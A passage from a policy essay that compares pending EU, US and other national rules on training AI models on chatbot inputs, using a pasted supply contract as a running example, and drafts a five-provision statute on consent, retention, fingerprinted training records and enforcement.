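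The Council's draft of 15 April removed the article. Agence Europe described the removal as final in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but the idea returned in a weaker form on 21 May. Tar and Newman (2026) reported its return in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. Under the new Recital 33a, AI processing "may be regarded as" serving a legitimate interest. Recitals guide courts in interpreting an EU law but aren't binding by themselves.

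The May draft didn't restore the unconditional right to object. Barczentewicz (2026), who supported the Commission's article, described it in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* as a bargain that would give developers a clearer legal basis and people a stronger right to refuse. In his view, the draft took away both.

Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and turned the recital back into an article, now numbered 88bis. Under Ireland's draft of 3 September, a company's processing of personal data "in the context of" AI development or operation "may be carried out for a legitimate interest of the controller" (quoted in Dunkel, 2026, *GDPR Doesn't Need Weakening. It Needs Enforcing*).

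The governments agreed on their position on 21 October. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the agreed article lets companies rely on legitimate interest both to develop and to operate AI, but they must still weigh that interest against people's interests. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply whatever legal ground a company uses. This is the ordinary right to object, which requires people to give reasons, so the article restores what the Commission's proposal offered developers but not what it offered the people whose data is used.

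### The charge of "digital expropriation"

The privacy group noyb has led the opposition. In *AI* (2026), its founder Max Schrems accuses governments of agreeing to "take our data and feed it to AI companies for free". The group argues that the article would make almost any processing lawful if done in the context of AI. That would include processing data about people who had never used an AI company's services, and chats or posts from decades ago. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Schrems. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) reports the same concern among European teachers' unions about pupils' data.

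The Council presents the article as a clarification. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said the wider package would reduce administrative burdens while keeping high standards of privacy. The article may change little. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* points out that companies could already assume with reasonable confidence that they could rely on legitimate interest for training, and could cite the EDPB's 2024 opinion.

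The new article's effect depends on how courts read "may be carried out for a legitimate interest". If the phrase establishes only that developing AI is a legitimate aim, which is the first step of the legitimate interest test, the article changes very little, because the EDPB already accepts that. If courts read it as a sign that the balance should normally favour the developer, noyb's view is much closer to the truth.

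The narrower reading fits the text better because Article 88bis refers back to the existing legitimate interest rule, which contains all three steps. The June draft's recital also left the GDPR's other provisions "unaffected", so a company that wanted to train on ten-year-old chats would still have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the original one. noyb's claim that processing would "automatically" be lawful is therefore overstated.

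But judges don't read such articles in isolation. The Cologne court let Meta train on old posts partly because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in AI. In the next close case, a judge could cite an article in the GDPR itself, which would carry more weight. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Stating that requirement in Article 88bis would have removed much of the doubt.

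noyb is mostly right that the safeguards add little. The agreed text refers to Article 21 and to Article 24, which requires companies to organise themselves so that they comply, and both apply to legitimate interest already. The reference to Article 21 could add something for training on other grounds, such as contract, where the ordinary right to object doesn't apply now. Few companies train on those grounds, though.

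### Health information typed into a chatbot

The Omnibus would also add an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health and other sensitive data, covering data that ends up in AI training by accident. This change matters more for the note about the manager's illness.

The Council has narrowed that exception several times. It covers only "incidental and residual" processing, and a company must first take measures to avoid collecting such data and must erase any it finds. If erasure is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, the company must keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. In the May draft, the article itself also required companies to check regularly that these measures work, but by June that requirement appeared only in a recital.

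The May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) added that the exception doesn't cover sensitive data "collected through prompts during the deployment" of an AI system such as a chatbot. The June draft widened this limit to data "directly acquired by or provided to" the system while it is in use, which would include uploaded files as well as typed questions. The company received the note about the illness this way, so it couldn't use the exception to train on the note.

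A company might argue that the limit applies only while the chatbot is answering, and not when engineers later add the same chat to a training set. That reading would defeat much of the limit's purpose, because a diagnosis mentioned in passing would lose its protection as soon as the company copied it. But the limit was in a recital rather than an article, which makes the argument easier to make. KIberblick's account of the October position describes the rest of the exception but not this limit, so anyone who wants to rely on the limit should check the final wording.

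Without the limit, the company would still have to show that the illness was in its data incidentally. A developer that trains on millions of chats knows that many will mention someone's health. A court might decide that something so predictable isn't incidental, particularly if the company's filter didn't screen for health details.

### Changes to pseudonymised data and access requests

The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data, so that information would fall outside the GDPR for any organisation that couldn't identify the person. The Council has kept the existing definition but included part of the idea in a new article on pseudonymisation. According to KIberblick, pseudonymised data wouldn't count as personal for a recipient that can't identify anyone. If the recipient passed the data to someone who can, the GDPR would apply again. Companies that handle data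 on a customer's instructions would stay under the GDPR in every case.

This largely follows the Court of Justice's ruling on Deloitte. It could matter if a chatbot company sold masked chats to another developer, which might then train on them without having any duties to the people described. This would apply only if the developer could not identify those people by any means it was reasonably likely to use, but an AI agent with web search can now identify some people for a few dollars.

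Another change could make it harder to find out what a company holds. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company could have called it abuse if the manager requested a copy of the chat partly to help the supplier prove that its formula had leaked. The Council's June draft instead required the company to demonstrate "an abusive intention", such as provoking a refusal to demand compensation. That rule is better for the manager, whose request would have an honest purpose even if it also helped someone else.

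### New trade secret rules in the Data Act

The Omnibus does contain something for businesses, but it concerns a different law, the EU's Data Act. That law lets people and firms that use connected products, such as industrial machines with sensors, obtain the data those products generate and have it sent to a third party. The company holding the data must share even trade secrets if the recipient agrees to keep them confidential, but it can refuse if disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage.

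The Commission proposed letting the holder also refuse when there is a high risk that the secret would end up with someone subject to a country whose laws protect trade secrets less well than the EU's, or whose courts don't enforce them. The Council's June draft kept this second reason, which also covers European firms under foreign control. The holder has to explain its refusal in writing and notify the authorities, and it can't refuse everyone from a particular country. The other side can challenge the decision.

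A manufacturer of industrial presses might use this rule if a customer asked it to send years of sensor data to an AI repair service controlled from such a country. The rule would then help against the kind of knowledge leak Brown describes. But the manufacturer would struggle to use it against most American AI companies, because US trade secret law is close to the EU's.

The rule also applies only when someone demands data under the Data Act. An employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot makes no such demand, and the chatbot company already has the text. The supplier would still have to rely on the existing trade secret directive and its own contracts.

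### Germany's vote and the European Parliament

Germany could have supported the AI article and still voted against the Council's position, because the governments voted on the whole package. According to noyb, the Council approved the article with German support, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

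The reported reasons for Germany's vote had little to do with AI training. Rudl's government sources mention the lack of an impact assessment, and Germany had also resisted parts of the new rules on cookies. KIberblick adds that Germany thought the package did too little to protect trade secrets. Ströbele Romero says Germany pressed hardest for further changes to the GDPR, including a plan to exempt some companies, charities and individuals. Germany therefore seems to have wanted looser data protection rules overall, though the claim that it supported Article 88bis itself comes from an opponent of the article.

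The vote also doesn't show which other countries support the article. Estonia had objected to it and voted against the package, but Spain, Bulgaria and Latvia had also objected and weren't among the three countries that voted no.

The European Parliament hasn't reached a position. Two members share responsibility for the proposal, and they disagree about its purpose. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, has said she won't compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right, thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. She also wants European data included in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least have to pay for it. In October the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

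Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can't negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission until it does. The EU's leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026. The current GDPR applies until a final text takes effect, so a company that trains on chats today can't rely on Article 88bis.

### The SECURE Data Act

The SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) would create a general federal privacy law, which the United States lacks. It follows the pattern of most state privacy laws. Companies above certain size thresholds would have to let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. They could collect only the data they reasonably need for the purposes they have disclosed.

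That last rule would matter most for training, but a company could list "training our models" among its purposes and then argue that it needs users' chats for that. California's current rule is stricter because it also includes a test of whether the use fits what the person would reasonably expect. As in California, the right to opt out of sale wouldn't stop a company from training its own model.

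State consumer privacy laws usually require consent before a company uses sensitive data such as a diagnosis, but most protect people only as consumers, not in their jobs. A federal law with the same limit would not protect a note about a manager's illness in a supply contract. If it also replaced California's privacy act, which does cover people at work, managers there would have less protection than they do now.

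The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the act, and individuals couldn't sue under it. This would spare companies from lawsuits over technical mistakes. It would also leave most people dependent on agencies with many other priorities, and the FTC took almost twelve years to bring its case over OkCupid's photos. Congress held a hearing on the bill in June 2026 but hadn't passed it by early December.

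### The dispute over state laws

Supporters of a single national law have a reasonable case. Many states still have no general privacy law, so people there would gain rights. Companies would also follow one set of definitions and deadlines instead of a different set in each state, which would help a start-up with two lawyers more than it would help Google.

Critics reply that Congress could achieve most of this with a national minimum that lets states be stricter, as the federal health privacy law does. States have also responded to AI faster than Congress, with Connecticut's disclosure rule and California's law on models that can output personal information. A federal law that overrode both without replacing them would reduce what people can learn about training and what they can do about it.

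How much state law a federal privacy bill would override depends on its wording. The words "related to" in the federal law on airlines, for example, were enough to defeat a California privacy claim. Congress can also list state laws that survive. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have overridden many state privacy laws but preserved those on wiretapping. A similar exception in a new federal law would let cases like the one against Otter continue.

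The 2022 bill also let individuals sue in some cases. It never reached a vote in the full House, partly because Californians objected to losing their own law. The SECURE Data Act faces the same objection and offers critics less in return than the 2022 bill did.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act in July 2025. The bill would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted works to train AI without their express consent.

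This would reverse the usual default. Leaving a training setting unchanged wouldn't count as permission, and the employee's consent wouldn't cover the manager. A company would have to remove other people's details from chats before training, or leave those chats out. Developers would object that no filter finds every personal detail scattered through ordinary conversation. They could be sued over names they had tried in good faith to remove.

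A strict consent rule might also favour the largest companies, which can ask hundreds of millions of users for consent with a single on-screen message. A small developer has no users to ask and would have to buy data from a company that has them. The present system has the same drawback, because the companies with the most users already have the most chats.

The right to sue would help the manager only if they could discover the training and prove it. The bill would do little for the supplier. Copyright might protect the wording of the contract, but it doesn't protect a method of setting prices.

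### What each proposal would do for the pasted contract

| Proposal | The manager's illness | The pricing formula |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus, Commission's version | The manager could object to the training without giving reasons. The company could use the new exception if the note was in its data incidentally. | The GDPR still wouldn't cover it. The new Data Act rule wouldn't apply to a pasted contract. |
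| Digital Omnibus, Council's position | The manager would have to give reasons for objecting. The exception is narrower, and the June draft excluded data given to a chatbot in use. | The same as under the Commission's version. |
| SECURE Data Act | Probably little protection, because laws of this type usually leave out people at work. A manager in California could lose existing rights. | No protection as business information. |
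| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The company would need the manager's own consent, and the manager could sue if it trained without it. | No protection for the formula itself, though copyright might cover the contract's wording. |

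## Writing a statute that would protect both kinds of information

None of the pending bills would specifically protect the supplier's pricing formula, and most would leave the manager to find out about the training on their own. A law that protected both kinds of information would have to settle several questions that those bills mostly leave open, starting with whom it protects.

### Protecting organisations as well as people

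The simplest approach is to treat a company as a person, as South Africa does. Its *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* covers information about living people and, "where it is applicable, an identifiable, existing juristic person", such as a company. That information expressly includes private or confidential correspondence. A company can ask what another organisation holds about it, request deletion and sue. It can also object on reasonable grounds to a use based on legitimate interests, and the act, unlike the GDPR, has no exception for compelling grounds.

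The supplier could argue that the contract it sent to the manufacturer is confidential correspondence. Michalsons, a South African law firm, lists confidential communications by a company's directors and employees among the more likely examples, but thinks courts will have to decide many others case by case.

A bigger weakness is that the act excludes information that nobody can link back to its subject. Once a filter removes the supplier's name, the act no longer protects the pricing formula, though a rival could still use it.

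Switzerland tried the same approach in its first data protection act, which took effect in 1993 and covered companies as well as people. The new act, described in kmu.admin.ch's *New Federal Act on Data Protection (nFADP)*, took effect on 1 September 2023 and covers only people's data. The government proposed this change in Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Botschaft zum Bundesgesetz über die Totalrevision des Bundesgesetzes über den Datenschutz* (2017), partly to match European rules.

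The Swiss justice department (EJPD) gives fuller reasons in *Änderung des Regierungs- und Verwaltungsorganisationsgesetzes (Schutz von Daten juristischer Personen durch Bundesorgane)* (2025). Few other countries protected companies' data, which complicated sending such data abroad. The protection had also mattered little in many areas, and laws on unfair competition and business secrets already provided much of the same protection. Companies still have constitutional rights against federal authorities, including access and deletion. The government kept older rules in force until August 2028 so that these authorities would have a legal basis for handling companies' data.

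The Swiss experience is a good reason not to give companies every right that people have. It is weaker evidence that existing laws are enough for AI training, because the government made that argument in 2017, before people began pasting contracts into chatbots. Trade secret law does little against a chatbot company that had no reason to suspect a breach.

A narrower rule would protect business information that is non-public, commercially valuable and shared in confidence. It would limit only what AI companies do with that information, and wouldn't give businesses a general right to see what others write about them.

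The main danger is that firms would use such a rule to hide wrongdoing. An employee who suspects fraud might ask a chatbot to explain some odd invoices. The statute should therefore impose duties only on the AI company and give the employer no new claim against the employee.

### Leaving training off until someone turns it on

King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require companies to ask users before training on their chats. They object to a two-tier system in which training is off by default for business customers and on by default for consumers, and point out that most people never change a default.

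Research on online advertising shows that defaults matter because few people change them. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions went to people who had used the industry's opt-out. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested cookie notices on a German shopping site and estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would opt in to third-party cookies if the boxes started unticked.

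Neither number is good evidence of what people want, because most people did nothing. Apple's tracking prompt is a better guide, since iPhone users have to pick one of two buttons. The analytics firm Flurry put the share who allowed tracking at about 25% worldwide in 2022, though other firms counted differently and got higher figures. People may be more willing to share data with a chatbot than with an advertiser, because it would help improve a tool they use, or less willing, because of what they have told it.

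If a company has 100 million users and 2% of them turn training off, it can train on the chats of the other 98 million. If it had to ask everyone for permission and 25% agreed, it could train on the chats of 25 million. That is far fewer people, but still a great many conversations.

It is hard to say how much this would harm the models. King and colleagues quote Microsoft as telling users that more varied conversations help Copilot serve "important regional languages, geographies, cultural references, and trending topics". Anthropic said in 2025 that chats would help its models with coding and reasoning and improve its detection of misuse. These benefits are plausible, because real questions reveal failures that invented ones miss, but neither explanation included a measurement. Anthropic competed with the other leading developers while it trained only on chats from users who had opted in.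 It then dropped that policy, presumably because it expected the extra data to be worth having.

People who agree to let a company train on their data may also differ from those who refuse, so the model could get worse for groups that tend to refuse. The company could pay people in those groups to contribute. This would cost more than using their data by default, but at least both sides would know about the bargain.

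China already regulates the choice in some detail. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services require consent or another legal basis for using personal information in training data. A 2024 technical standard adds that companies must have a record of users' authorisation before training on what they enter. Companies must also let users turn this off within four clicks of the main screen, a crude limit but one that an inspector can check quickly.

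South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with labelling AI output and with high-impact systems, and leaves training on personal data to the country's privacy law. Under that law, the privacy regulator fined the start-up Scatter Lab about 103 million won (roughly $90,000) in 2021 over its chatbot Lee Luda. The company had trained the chatbot on private messages that people had submitted to its other apps, in some cases to have their relationships analysed. Its privacy policy mentioned developing new services, but the regulator did not accept this as consent. A statute should therefore require requests for consent to mention training explicitly.

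The people on the other side of those conversations submitted nothing, and neither did the manager. The strictest rule would ban training on any chat that mentions someone else, but that would exclude much ordinary conversation. King and colleagues propose that companies filter personal information out of chats by default. A statute could require companies to take reasonable steps to do this, and to check for illnesses and confidentiality notices as well as names.

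### Free services and changes to the terms

A company that has to ask for consent could charge people who refuse, for example by offering the free version only to those who agree. South Korea's privacy law forbids companies to refuse a service because someone won't consent to the collection of more data than the service needs. One objection to such a rule is that free chatbots depend on user data, and that people with little money would lose most if companies withdrew them. This objection is serious, and it might justify letting people trade their own data for a lower price.

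A lower price for the user doesn't justify training on other people's information. If a chatbot costs $20 a month, or nothing with training switched on, an employee saves $240 a year by letting the chatbot's provider train on a supplier's formula and a manager's diagnosis. The provider can't easily tell whose information is in a chat, so the simpler rule is that the price must not depend on whether the user allows training. The provider could still limit use of the free version or show advertisements.

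Companies can also change their terms after they have the data. In 2024, Meta announced that from 26 June it could train on public posts, including ones written long before. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes how Brazil's privacy regulator, the ANPD, suspended the training on 2 July without first deciding whether it was lawful. The ANPD doubted that users who posted for friends and family could have expected this use. Meta had notified Europeans by email and in its apps, but Brazilians could learn of the change only from its privacy pages and needed eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

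The ANPD upheld the suspension on 10 July because Meta had given no dates for its promised improvements. It lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta supplied a plan. Meta had to give at least 30 days' notice, offer a simpler form to users and non-users, replace identifying details before training, and leave out data from people under 18. Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reports that the notices began on 3 September.

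Brazil's case shows that a regulator can stop training within a week and get better terms within two months. Those terms made it easier for users to opt out but did not require Meta to ask their permission. The regulator, the ANPD, did not decide whether the training was legal, and it was unclear whether Meta had already trained on some of the posts.

A statute could require fresh consent before a company applies new terms to old data. Developers would object that they can't foresee every good use of the data they hold, and that constant requests teach people to click without reading. Those problems shrink if the company asks only when it wants to use old chats in a new way, and leaves those chats alone if the user doesn't answer. Adding a message to an old chat shouldn't count as consent to use the earlier messages.

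### What remains after the names are gone

Many laws stop applying once a company has de-identified data, and the usual debate is about how easily someone could re-identify it. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper in which Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, warns that narrowing the EU's definition of personal data would fundamentally undermine data protection.

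Japan has chosen a more permissive rule. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* reports that an act promulgated on 17 July 2026 makes it easier to use data for statistics and AI development, and applies to foreign companies serving people in Japan. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti*, companies can collect personal data, including sensitive data, for these purposes without consent. IAPP's *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* notes that the underlying concept, "statistical processing", does not give companies unlimited permission.

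The reasoning behind Japan's exception is sound for real statistics, because an average over thousands of patients harms none of them. A language model is a harder case because it learns averages but can also memorise a particular phone number or price. The exception therefore relies on developers to keep individual details out of what their models produce.

Legal 500's *Japan* explains that the bill also responded to doubts about whether an AI provider that handles a client's data is merely acting for that client. In South Africa, such a provider may process personal information only with the client's knowledge or authorisation. The rule is clear, but a broad permission in the provider's standard terms could satisfy it.

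A statute that protected the formula too would have to cover the content that remains after de-identification. It is difficult to decide where that protection should end. If 500 manufacturers' records all show that a certain bearing fails in cold weather, no single firm should be able to keep that lesson out of every model. Government statisticians face a similar problem when they publish industry totals, and many withhold a figure if one or two firms account for most of it. A statute could exempt published figures drawn from at least 20 organisations, with none supplying more than 10% of the data, though these thresholds are only illustrative. An AI vendor with six customers in one trade would fail that test. The exemption should not cover the weights of a model trained on the underlying records.

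### Short retention and the detection of misuse

The less text a company keeps, the less a thief, a curious employee or a court can obtain. But a company that deletes each message immediately can't detect attacks spread over many messages. Because both risks are real, this is the most difficult conflict for the statute to resolve.

| Rule | What it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scan each message and delete it at once | Nearly everything a customer enters | Attacks spread over many messages |
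| Keep only messages that look suspicious | Most customers' text | Attacks in which no single message looks suspicious |
| Keep everything for 30 days, for safety only | Older text, and all text from training | Attacks spread over a longer time; theft within the 30 days |
| Let the customer store the text | The text from the AI company's staff | Attacks by the customer itself |

Under Anthropic's system, the customer stores the text and the customer's staff receive any warnings. This suits a bank worried about a rogue employee, but not an anonymous account whose owner is the attacker, because the warning would go to the attacker.

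A sensible rule would set a short retention limit for everyone and let organisations that have passed an identity check store their own text. A 30-day limit is a compromise rather than a scientific result. King and colleagues note that OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days and Google for three days, which suggests that the companies disagree about how long they need.

How a company uses stored text matters as much as how long it keeps it. A company that keeps text to look for hackers shouldn't be able to use it to improve its chatbot. Training a model that only detects misuse is a more reasonable exception, because such a model doesn't write answers and so is unlikely to reveal the contract to a stranger. Companies would also need to keep confirmed cases of misuse for longer, because otherwise attackers could wait a month for the records to be deleted and then start again.

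### Records that someone can check

These limits do little if only the company knows what it trained on. Japan's draft rules offer a simple, partial remedy. Each data-sharing deal that relies on the consent exception would appear on a web page naming both parties (Rijo, 2026, *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*). A supplier that saw its customer's name there could at least ask what the customer had shared. The page wouldn't help with a chat that an employee typed in, since there is no deal between two companies to list.

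For that, the company needs a way to search what it used. Keeping a full copy of the training data would allow this but would conflict with deleting inputs after 30 days. Fingerprints are a possible compromise. Software turns each run of, say, eight words into a code that nobody can directly turn back into text, and the company keeps the codes and deletes the text. The sentence "The price is cost plus 14 per cent, adjusted each quarter for steel" has 13 words, so it gives six overlapping runs. If the supplier later submits the sentence and all six codes match, the company almost certainly had it.

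A rival who guessed the wording of the sentence could submit it with every whole percentage from 0 to 99 and see which version matched a fingerprint. The company should therefore protect the fingerprints with a secret key, limit the number of searches, and answer only people who can show that the document is theirs or about them. Fingerprints also fail if the company has reworded the text, but they would still be much better for the supplier than the statistical tests available to outsiders.

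An auditor then has to check that the records are complete. A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, so the regulator should appoint the auditor and the company should pay. Developers would object that this exposes their methods and their customers' text to more people. To limit this, the auditor could work on the company's own computers and take away only the results. A yearly audit might still be too expensive for small developers, so the law could exempt them from it but require them to keep records.

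### Stopping a breach and binding buyers

The SECURE Data Act would give a company 45 days to correct a violation before it faced formal sanctions, according to CyberScoop's *House Republicans roll out national privacy bill*. That is reasonable for a missing privacy notice but makes less sense for unlawful training, because a company can't reliably remove the data's influence from a trained model.

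Regulators need to be able to act before training ends. Japan's conditions for emergency orders were too strict, and its regulator issued only one in 20 years, as the law professor Katsuya Uga points out in the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026). The 2026 reform lowers the threshold for orders. It also adds financial penalties, though Anadolu Ajansı reports that these apply to misuse of the data of more than 1,000 people. A developer that trained unlawfully on millions of chats would exceed that number, but one that trained a specialist tool on a single firm's staff records might not. Uga regrets that the reform left out lawsuits by consumer groups.

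South Africa's regulator can issue binding notices and fines of up to 10 million rand, well under $1 million, according to Acts Online's *Information Regulator Escalates Formal Enforcement Under POPIA and PAIA* (2026). A large AI company could treat such a fine as a minor cost, so the regulator should also be able to order it to withdraw a model. Because withdrawal would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, the company should have a chance to show that nobody can recover the information from the model, and time to move customers to another version.

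If a company could escape liability by losing its training records, it would have a reason to keep poor ones. The statute could presume that a company with missing records trained on all the data it held at the time. This would sometimes punish a careless company for training that never happened, which is harsh, but only the company could have kept the records that would settle the question.

The statute should also bind anyone who acquires inputs or an organisation's internal records for AI training, including from a bankrupt seller. EPIC criticised the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines because they cover only datasets built for AI training from the start. That would leave out data brokers, which collect information to sell for many purposes. A statute limited to chats would have a similar gap, because it wouldn't cover deals such as Google's bid for Spirit Airlines' archive.

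### What strict rules might cost

The closest evidence comes from the GDPR, and much of it is unfavourable. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that young technology firms in the EU raised less money after the law took effect than comparable American ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that new releases fell by half.

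*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that after the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. This is partly a drawback and partly an intended effect, since one of the law's aims was to make firms keep less data.

These studies measure the effect of a whole code of privacy law on the whole economy. A rule about AI training would restrict far fewer firms and would benefit most businesses. It could still do harm by protecting the companies that already have the most data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers the week after the GDPR took effect, and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded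 by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers.

If users agreed at the same rate everywhere, requiring consent wouldn't change the ratio of contributors between large and small companies. With 25% agreeing, a company with 500 million users would have 125 million contributors, still 500 times as many as the 250,000 at a start-up with one million users. But the start-up might no longer have enough chats to be useful for training, while the large company would keep models it had already trained under the old default. A new rule could reduce that advantage by requiring consent for stored chats too, but it couldn't remove it without making companies withdraw existing models.

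The UK has responded to such concerns by changing what its regulator must consider. Barczentewicz notes that the Information Commissioner's Office now has to weigh privacy against innovation, competition and the prevention of crime. The UK's 2025 data act also lists interests that companies can rely on without the usual balancing, such as responding to emergencies, but AI training isn't among them. The UK has therefore left most of the question to its regulator, which can adapt as the technology changes, but firms have less certainty in the meantime.

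Barczentewicz, who generally favours looser rules, warns against letting the body that enforces a law define its scope. That is a good argument for settling the main questions in the statute itself, even for people who disagree with him about the answers.

### Five provisions in plain words

In the following draft, "AI company" means anyone who trains a model that people outside the customer's organisation can use, so a firm could still have a model trained solely for itself.

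> (1) An AI company may train on what a customer enters only if the customer has said yes to a separate question about training, with two equally prominent answers. Not answering counts as saying no. The company must not refuse, limit or price a service according to the answer. It must ask again before it applies new terms to material it already holds.
>
> (2) A customer's consent does not cover private information about someone else, or business information that is non-public, commercially valuable and shared in confidence. The AI company must take reasonable steps to remove both before training, and stop using them when it learns of them. Removing names does not end this protection if the private fact or confidential method remains. Statistics that reveal nothing about any one person or organisation are exempt.
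>
> (3) The AI company must keep inputs confidential and delete them within 30 days, unless the customer chooses to store them. If it reasonably suspects that text shows misuse, it may keep that text for up to one year, and confirmed cases for longer if the regulator agrees. It may use this text only to investigate misuse and to train models that only detect misuse.
>
> (4) While a model is in use, and for five years afterwards, the AI company must keep a record of the model's training sources, the consents it relied on, and protected fingerprints of the text. It must tell anyone with a genuine interest in a passage, within 30 days, whether the passage was in the training data. An auditor appointed by the regulator must test these records each year. If records are missing, the law presumes that the company trained on what it held.
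>
> (5) The regulator may suspend training while it investigates. An AI company that breaks these rules must tell the people and organisations affected, compensate them, and withdraw the model within six months unless it proves that nobody can reasonably recover their information. Anyone who acquires inputs, an organisation's internal records or a model trained on either has the same duties, even if the seller is bankrupt.

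The phrase "reasonable steps" in the second provision is the most open to dispute. A duty to remove everything would be impossible to meet, and a duty weaker than "reasonable steps" would let companies use filters that look only for names and account numbers. The regulator could publish test documents, including some like the supply contract, and require filters to reach a certain score on them.

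### Trying the draft on the pasted contract

Suppose the employee pastes the contract into a personal account on 1 March. If they have ignored or refused the request to train on their chats, the AI company can't train on the contract. The company must delete the text by 31 March, unless the employee saves the chat or the company suspects misuse. Many people like to keep their chat history, so the contract might stay on the company's servers for years, where a thief could find it.

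If the employee has agreed to training, the company must still try to remove the formula and the note about the manager's illness. A "confidential" heading should be enough to exclude the whole document. The filter could easily miss the formula in an email where a colleague typed it without such a label. The company wouldn't have broken the law in that case if its filter was reasonable.

The supplier could then submit a sentence from its own copy of the contract and find out whether the company had trained on it. The manager would have the same right but has probably never seen the note, so wouldn't know which words to submit. Searching for the manager's name wouldn't help if the filter had masked it.

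The draft would also help the supplier in an ordinary trade secret case. Its third provision gives every AI company a duty of confidentiality, so the supplier could argue that pasting the information hadn't destroyed its secrecy.

Several harms would remain. The draft doesn't ban human review, so a reviewer could read about the manager's illness during the 30 days, and the reviewer's duty to keep quiet might not be much comfort. The manufacturer's staff could still email the contract to a rival. Even a chatbot that never trained on the contract might work out the formula from published prices, or guess from a few public facts that the manager is ill.

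The law also wouldn't reach every model. If a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may have copies, and withdrawing the original doesn't delete them. A foreign company with no assets or customers in the country could ignore the statute, just as it can ignore privacy law now. And if the rival had learned the supplier's formula and used it to win a contract, compensation might cover the lost profit, but nobody could make the formula secret again.
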